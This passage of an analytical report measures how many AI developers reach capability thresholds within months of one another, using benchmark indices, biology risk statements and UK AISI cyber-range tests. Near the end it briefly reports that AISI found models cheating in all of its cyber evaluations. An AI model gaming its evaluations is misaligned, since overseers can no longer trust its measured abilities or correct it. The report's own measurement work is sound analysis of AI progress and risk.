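Spies probably shortened that time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was a close copy. Other countries had help too. British scientists worked on the American bomb during the war, China received Soviet technical assistance in the 1950s, and Britain's long-range missiles of 1968 were Polaris missiles bought from the United States. The dates measure how quickly countries could obtain a weapon by any means, including theft and purchase. That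 is the right measure for counting dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show how long independent work would have taken.

Governments also misjudged who was racing. Many scientists on the American bomb project feared that Germany would get there first, but Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. In the late 1950s, Americans worried about a "missile gap", although the Soviet Union had deployed very few long-range missiles. In pre-emption models, each side can see how far the other has got, but in these cases the leader kept racing because it overestimated its rival.

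Britain, France and China also kept working on an atomic bomb although they were far behind. A country with its own bomb can deter an attack even if four others built theirs first, so building one late was still very valuable.

Bostrom's table is weak evidence about how close together a larger group of competitors would finish. Its rows are not independent, because the same two countries lead all of them and one technology often helped with another. For example, the Soviet rocket that launched the first satellite was a modified long-range missile. The table also leaves out countries that tried and stopped. Most importantly, each race had only two serious contenders at the start, so no more than two could have finished together. If five countries had begun in the same year with similar budgets, the third might not have finished years behind.

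## How many developers are within a few months of the leader

More developers are competing in AI than competed in the early weapons races. At least ten companies in the United States and China now build advanced AI models. Independent testers can try most of these models soon after release, so outsiders can date each company's progress to the day, at least for released models.

### Putting models on one scale

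A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. A single benchmark can't track the gap between developers for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything on it right.

The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks and 264 scored models. The method is item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, choosing the values that best predict all the known results:

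expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50%, and s is how sharply scores rise around that point. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and s = 0.2, models at 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 180 and 190 would both score more than 99%, so distinguishing them would require a harder benchmark.

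The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The 90% range for a recent model typically extends two or three points, or about two months, either side of its score.

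Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds results, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. When Lee first compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, they had 166 and 164 points. By 23 October, they had 169 and 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Lags are only reliable when all the scores come from the same version of the index.

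### Turning points into months

A developer's lag behind the leader is the number of days since its best score was first reached by any developer.

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, it was 70 days (2.3 months) behind OpenAI, which had first passed that model's score on 11 December. Google then released no higher-scoring model for almost six months, so its lag grew by one day every day.

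| Date | Event | Google's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3 |
| 12 August 2026 | Last day before its next improvement | 8.0 |
| 13 August 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.3 |
| 12 October 2026 | Last day before a much larger improvement | About 7 |
| 13 October 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Argon | 1.4 |

Every developer's lag follows this sawtooth pattern, so a single figure depends heavily on whether the developer has just released a model.

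Both the high and the low points of the lag correspond to real delays in crossing a threshold. If a dangerous ability appeared at a score just above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, OpenAI would have crossed that threshold in December 2025 and Google in August 2026, 8.0 months later. If it appeared at exactly Gemini 3.7 Flash's score, OpenAI would have crossed in March 2026 and Google 5.3 months later. The follower's lag is therefore smallest when measured on the day it releases a model.

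A developer's lag is also hard to measure exactly because the best score rises in jumps, and a follower's score usually falls between two successive best scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind because it scored between two OpenAI models from February and March. Comparing smooth trend lines for China and the US gave 6.1 months.

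All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. But a leader considering a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. These two times differ if the companies are improving at different speeds. If a leader is 8 points ahead and gains 29 points a year, it passed the follower's current level 3.3 months ago. A follower that gains 15 points a year will need 6.4 months to gain those 8 points.

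Forecasts of catching up are uncertain too. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the same analysis of Kimi K3 projected that Moonshot would match it around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range starting on 7 November. Moonshot seems to have matched it before that range began. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available on 23 October and matched Claude Fable 5.1 in a comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Fable 5.1's ECI score is higher than the estimate for Mythos Preview, although Raschka's comparison used a different index.

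### The ranking in autumn 2026

Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 cover releases up to 13 August. The table lists the best model from each developer less than a year behind the leader, with lags calculated by the method above.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Lag on 1 September, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 4.3 |
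| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.8 |

By this rule, one developer was within three months of the frontier, five were within six months and ten were within twelve.

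The first two counts depend on a small difference in scores. OpenAI's score was less than a point below Anthropic's, well within the margin of error, and OpenAI had held the record until 9 June. Its lag looks long only because it reached that score in April. It makes more sense to call the two companies tied, which raises the three-month count to two.

The six developers from Moonshot to Meta in the table are also within about two points of one another. Three fall just inside the six-month window and three just outside it, because OpenAI happened to release one model in February and a better one in March. A seven-month window would raise the count from five to eight.

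The ranking changed almost immediately. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In Mantell and Stewart's October ranking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, matching Fable 5.1, which had been released six weeks before it. The number of developers within three months of the leader had risen to three.

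According to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November, and the record had changed hands 12 times since March 2023. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, confirms that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places. Google also had a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested it on their own benchmark and called it an impressive improvement.

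The positions of xAI and Meta in December are less clear, because their August models are the latest with a known ECI score. If neither had released anything better by 3 December, both would have been almost ten months behind.

The order of developers changes with the measure used. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers people prefer when they don't know which model wrote which. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that Anthropic led it in March 2026 with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. On the ECI that month, OpenAI was clearly ahead and xAI was fourth.

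The leader can also differ by subject. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. So a developer's lag in general capability is only a rough guide to its lag in a particular dangerous ability, such as cyberattack.

### Chinese and open-weight models

OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has set every ECI record since GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch's September scores, Chinese developers had matched 15 of those records by mid-August 2026, taking seven months on average. The quickest match took just under four months. The slowest, matching GPT-4, took 18 months, and without it the average is 6.2 months. These averages are slightly too low because they leave out three newer records that no Chinese model had matched yet.

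Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so estimates for China and for open-weight models overlap. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models overall. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

The gap is wider on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. This is likely because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public questions or very similar tasks. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this and warns that its index may understate the gap.

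However, the private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in December using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index is another estimate based on item response theory, drawn from the company's own tests (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

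Amazon is not in the September table because it did not release Ergo until 1 December. By Raschka's figures, Amazon falls just inside a six-month window, and Moonshot falls two days outside a three-month window.

The choice of index can affect the measured gap more than the passage of a few months. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a different Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight was on agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi K3's successor scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (both 53) and behind only Opus 5.5 (58).

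Forecasts have a similar problem. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend in the Intelligence Index to predict when open-weight models would catch up. On the predicted day, Raschka still found a three-month gap on the Progress Index.

### How many cross within each window

A rough count needs only the smallest and largest lag that each developer has had. The table uses eight developers' lags from 2024 to February 2026, measured against the ECI's trend line. A negative lag means that a developer was ahead of the trend. If every lag between the two extremes is equally likely, then

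chance of being within w months = (w − smallest lag) / (largest lag − smallest lag)

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 counting as 1.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 | 46% | 85% | 100% |
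| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 | 31% | 81% | 100% |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 | 19% | 48% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 | 12% | 42% | 100% |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 17.8 | 0% | 11% | 56% |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 | 0% | 7% | 48% |
| Expected number | | | 1.7 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Adding the chances gives an average of 1.7 developers within three months, 4.1 within six and 7.0 within twelve.

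This method has weaknesses. It measures distance from a trend line instead of from the actual leader, so it allows for times when no developer is near the front. If the developers' lags are independent, there is a 10% chance that none of the eight is within three months, although a real cluster always includes the leader. The method also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, and it relies on extreme lags from the past. Meta's largest lag dates from just before it released a much better series of models, and by September Meta was less than seven months behind.

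Treating every lag between a developer's shortest and longest as equally likely is reasonable between two consecutive releases, since the lag rises steadily from its lowest point to its highest. Over several releases, this assumption gives too much weight to the shortest and longest lags, which the developer may have reached only once.

Epoch's release data allow a more direct count. The next table gives the cluster size, including the first developer, for thresholds five points apart from 130 to 155. A developer crosses a threshold when it first releases a model that scores at or above it.

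| ECI score | First developer and date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Anthropic, 20 June 2024 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 135 | OpenAI, 12 September 2024 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 140 | OpenAI, 17 December 2024 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 145 | OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 150 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 155 | OpenAI, 11 December 2025 | 1 | 2 | At least 8 |
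| Average | | 1.8 | 3.7 | 9.0 |

The last average leaves out the score of 155 because its twelve-month period doesn't end until 11 December 2026. Eight developers had already reached that score by mid-August.

The two methods nearly agree for three and six months. They differ for twelve months mainly because the first covers only eight developers. The direct count includes any company with a scored model, and the companies in the cluster change. Microsoft and Mistral are in it at 130, but by 150 Moonshot and Z.ai have replaced them.

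Tiny differences in score can change the three-month and six-month counts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after the first model to pass 155 but scored 154.98. Another 0.02 points would have raised the three-month count from one developer to two. At the 145 threshold, a DeepSeek model missed the six-month cluster by 0.01 points. The scores have margins of error of two points or more, so any single row could easily be off by one or two developers.

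The three-month and six-month clusters shrank at the two highest scores, but the decline doesn't seem to have lasted. On the October scores, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reached a score of 166 between 1 September and 13 October. Moonshot would be a fourth if Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI as it does on Raschka's index.

For general capability, a reasonable estimate is that about two developers are within three months of the first, though one to four is plausible. The estimate rises to about four within six months and eight to ten within twelve.

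### Models that outsiders cannot see

All these counts use a model's release date as the date its developer crossed a threshold, but as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lags between developers would be the same if they all waited equally long before release, but the counts are wrong if some wait longer than others.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how far a developer's internal models can be ahead of public ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until 7 April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates its ECI score at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. In late February, the best publicly released model, from OpenAI, scored about 156.

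The order in which the two companies passed 161 depends on which date one uses for Anthropic.

| Date used for Anthropic | Anthropic passes 161 | OpenAI's release above 161 | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 23 April | OpenAI, by 47 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 7 April | 23 April | Anthropic, by 16 days |
| First known internal access to Mythos Preview | 24 February | 23 April | Anthropic, by 58 days |

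Even the last row may be wrong. The February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and OpenAI must have had its own model for some time before releasing it. The two companies could have passed 161 in the same week, or one could have been months ahead.

Public scores can therefore overstate the gap between developers as well as understate it. A company that appears to be three months behind may already be testing a model as good as the leader's. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September, two weeks before its public release, so the model was at most four weeks behind Fable 5.1 rather than six.

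According to the same analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic may have been holding back their best models in July because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. The analysis also suggested that American companies' longer safety testing could add about a month to their true lead over China. If so, the clusters that include Chinese developers are smaller than public scores imply. But this assumes that Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, and outsiders know little about what those companies keep private.

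Outside inspectors can occasionally see more. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models and their benchmark scores. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI, up from 15 before that. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. No comparable inspection covers Anthropic's rivals, so METR's results can't establish how far ahead Anthropic was.

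## Who crossed each dangerous threshold, and when

General capability scores are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. System cards, which are the safety documents developers publish with new models, provide more direct evidence, as do government tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models from several developers. Either kind of evidence can appear weeks or months after a model crosses a threshold.

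### Biology

Until May 2025, the leading developers said their models did not have dangerous abilities in biology. By the end of August, four had said their best models might. The list below comes from *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch.

| Developer | First model | Date of statement | Weapons it had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
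| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Biological and chemical, but mainly biological |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August 2025 (model released in July) | Biological and chemical |

These statements were about possible danger. Anthropic called its new protections "precautionary and provisional" and said its models had improved so much that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

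Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the biology tests of eight developers. They found no strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon, but they thought it plausible enough that Anthropic was largely right to act. Models scored nearly perfectly on most public question sets, which don't measure hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment. On the harder Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the leading models of summer 2025 beat almost all of them.

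It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI crossed first. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and Ho and Berg considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Nobody outside the companies knew how it would have done on Anthropic's main biology trial. If it was above Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI crossed a month before Anthropic. OpenAI said at the time that its models of that generation were not dangerous, but the AI Lab Watch post argues that it had not shown this. In June 2025, after Anthropic's statement but before its own, OpenAI announced extra precautions because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

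Four is also a minimum, because a company that doesn't test has nothing to declare, however capable its models are. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested for biological risk. Of these companies, only xAI then made a statement that summer.

By December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said that a model had reached the more advanced biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

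According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, the September verdict was based mostly on sessions in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas below expert level. Another company could not easily repeat those sessions on its own model, so the dates would be hard to compare even if both companies announced that they had crossed the threshold.

### Cyberattack

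Developers' announcements are of little use for counting how many have reached dangerous cyberattack capability, because Anthropic has no threshold for it. AISI's tests are a better basis for a count because models from different companies have attempted the same tasks.

AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take one over from start to finish without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

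Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's separate expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. A model can therefore be far ahead of the trend and still have a rival close behind it.

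In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic crossed this threshold without releasing a new model, so a list of release dates would not show it.

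Both networks were easy targets in some respects, with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models.

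AISI published these results on 1 December 2026, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Dating the crossing by publication would place it almost three months too late.

AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, but its findings fit that rating less well. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened targets, and OpenAI says that in its own tests Astra broke through a hardened browser. Whether Astra has crossed the threshold depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened.

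### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyberattack capability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months using Epoch AI's cyber index.

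| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
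| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI also warned that its July figure could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were a much larger jump than earlier models had been.

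A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then, and the most capable of them succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

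Kimi K3's typical performance was much weaker. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. That is close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, had managed. The lag is therefore about three months if one success is enough, and about five months if judged by typical performance. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

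Results on AISI's short tasks also suggest that three developers may have crossed OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack within about four months, though only OpenAI announced it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the month it first treated a model as High. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month and did about as well on these tasks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched both in June. If that performance is enough for High, Anthropic crossed the threshold within weeks of OpenAI, and Z.ai crossed it four months later.

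### Automated AI research

By November 2026, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for automated AI research, while Anthropic had not declared that any of its models had crossed its own threshold. Anthropic came closest in April, when it judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to *Section 1*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card. The model was better than past trends predicted, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI speeding up its research.

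Anthropic sounded more certain in June, when it wrote that Mythos 5 was on the expected trend and well below the company's human engineers. METR's outside tests were consistent with that. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was also well below the company's human researchers.

These statements don't show that OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI's High threshold is lower than Anthropic's, so a model with capabilities between the two would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

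Anthropic's statements are also hard to compare over time. In 2025, one of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By April 2026, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, another part of the same summary, Anthropic described the danger as AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that could replace one junior researcher would have crossed the 2025 threshold but could be far short of the 2026 one.

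The existing declarations therefore give one date for OpenAI's High and no lag at all. A common test could supply one. METR measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. AISI calculates from METR's results that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that continues, then

lag in months = 4.2 × log₂(leader's task length / follower's task length)

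If the leader's model can complete 16-hour tasks, a rival whose model can complete 8-hour tasks is 4.2 months behind, and one whose model can complete only 4-hour tasks is 8.4 months behind. But these are software tasks, and a model could complete long ones without being able to choose a good research question.

### The dates side by side

Each lag below is measured using the same kind of date for every developer in its row. The biology row uses the dates of the developers' statements. The rows for AISI's tests use the date the developer announced or released the model, except for Cooling Tower, where only the date of AISI's report is available.

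| Threshold or test | First | Second | Third | First to second | First to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: dangerous help is possible | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind and xAI, August 2025 | About 2 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Biology: novel weapons | None declared | – | – | – | – |
| Cyber: level of GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks | Anthropic and OpenAI, February 2026 | Tied for first | Z.ai, June 2026 | Less than a month | 4 months |
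| Cyber: The Last Ones | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 | Moonshot, 16 July 2026 | 16 days | 100 days |
| Cyber: Cooling Tower | Anthropic, May 2026 | None known | – | – | – |
| Cyber: Zero Energy | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | No other developer tested | – | – | – |
| AI research: OpenAI's High | OpenAI, by November 2026 | No comparable statement | – | – | – |

Three rows have enough dates to count how many developers crossed a threshold at about the same time. In biology, four developers crossed within three months, with xAI close to the edge of that window. In both cyber rows, two crossed within three months and three within six. Based on general capability scores, one would expect about two developers within three months and about four within six. The cyber counts are close to this, and the biology count is high.

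The cyber counts are minimums. For instance, if Google made one of the four closed models that had completed The Last Ones by July, Moonshot could be the fourth developer to complete it instead of the third.

They also depend on how reliably a model must succeed. If crossing meant completing The Last Ones in at least half of attempts, Anthropic would have crossed in May with its newer checkpoint, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Kimi K3 would have crossed.

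### What could create or hide a cluster

The four biology statements are unlikely to have fallen so close together by luck. Suppose that n companies each make a statement at a random time in the same year. The chance that all of the statements fall within a fraction r of the year is

n × r^(n−1) − (n − 1) × r^n

For four companies and a quarter of a year, the chance is about 5%. The real chance is somewhat higher, because there were more than four developers and the calculation includes only the four that made a statement.

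Developers usually declare a crossing when they release a model, so release timing can make crossings look more or less clustered than they were. In August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with possible biological dangers. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their first statements about such dangers for earlier models, and xAI's August statement was about a model it had released in July. The August releases therefore explain little of the biology cluster.

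A more serious possibility is that the companies copied each other's caution. Once Anthropic had said that it could not rule the danger out, a rival with a similar model would have found it harder to say that its own was safe. xAI fits this explanation best, since it made its statement a month or more after releasing Grok 4. Dating xAI by the model's release would put it in July, ahead of Google DeepMind. However, the companies' models were close at the time. On Epoch AI's general index, three developers reached a score of 145 within three months of April 2025. Copying may have brought the dates of the statements closer together, but it probably doesn't explain the whole cluster.

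Companies can also be slow to declare a crossing. Ho and Berg point out that a developer has a reason to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra work and restrictions. If several companies hold back until one of them announces a crossing, their announcements will come close together even if their models crossed the threshold many months apart.

Differences in definition matter least for the biology statements, because Anthropic and OpenAI both considered a person with basic technical training who wants to make a weapon. Even so, outsiders could not check whether the two companies applied the same standard. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant extra risk appeared to be five times that score. Ho and Berg note that this would be 125%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible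 scores.

Government testers have uneven access to models, which can hide that several developers have crossed a threshold at about the same time. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. The White House's voluntary scheme to review certain closed models for cyber risk reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

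Uneven testing also makes the developer whose models are tested most more likely to be recorded as crossing a threshold. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark scores, warns that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result, and that testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Suppose two developers' models are equally good, each with a 10% chance of completing a simulated network on any attempt. If the first developer has one model and testers run it ten times, they have a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. If the second developer has five models and testers run each of them ten times, the chance is 99.5%. The first developer therefore has a 35% chance of appearing not to have crossed the threshold, even though its model is just as good.

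Ten attempts are also too few to measure a model's reliability well. Kimi K3 succeeded once, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview each succeeded three times, which is consistent with rates from 7% to 65%. Those two models may have been equally reliable, or one may have been several times more reliable than the other.

The test itself can be too easy or have other faults. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's short suite every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six, so those tasks could not show a gap between them. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and that limits on computing power change both a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to improve.

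Zero Energy is the clearest case in which the cluster size could change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If AISI finds that Fable 5.1 can also complete the network with the model's safeguards off, the cluster size will rise from one to two, and Anthropic will have crossed the threshold first.

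## Why AI developers arrive close together, and what could spread them out

Anthropic and OpenAI crossed a difficult threshold within 16 days of each other in April 2026, which would rarely happen if companies worked in isolation. Frontier developers buy similar chips, read the same papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products.

### Shared chips, methods and staff

Most American developers train their models on chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. A new generation of chips therefore lets several developers train larger models at about the same time. US export rules are meant to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, but in July 2026 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier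 US models by a wide margin*.

Published methods spread even more easily. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper in 2017. Chinese developers publish their methods too, and many release their models' weights. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays one explanation from people in the field, that DeepSeek supplies a nearly state-of-the-art base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with their own later training. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models.

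Published methods don't necessarily help followers catch up, because leaders can copy followers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this argument about companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power. If both sides adopt the same improvement, the tenfold difference remains.

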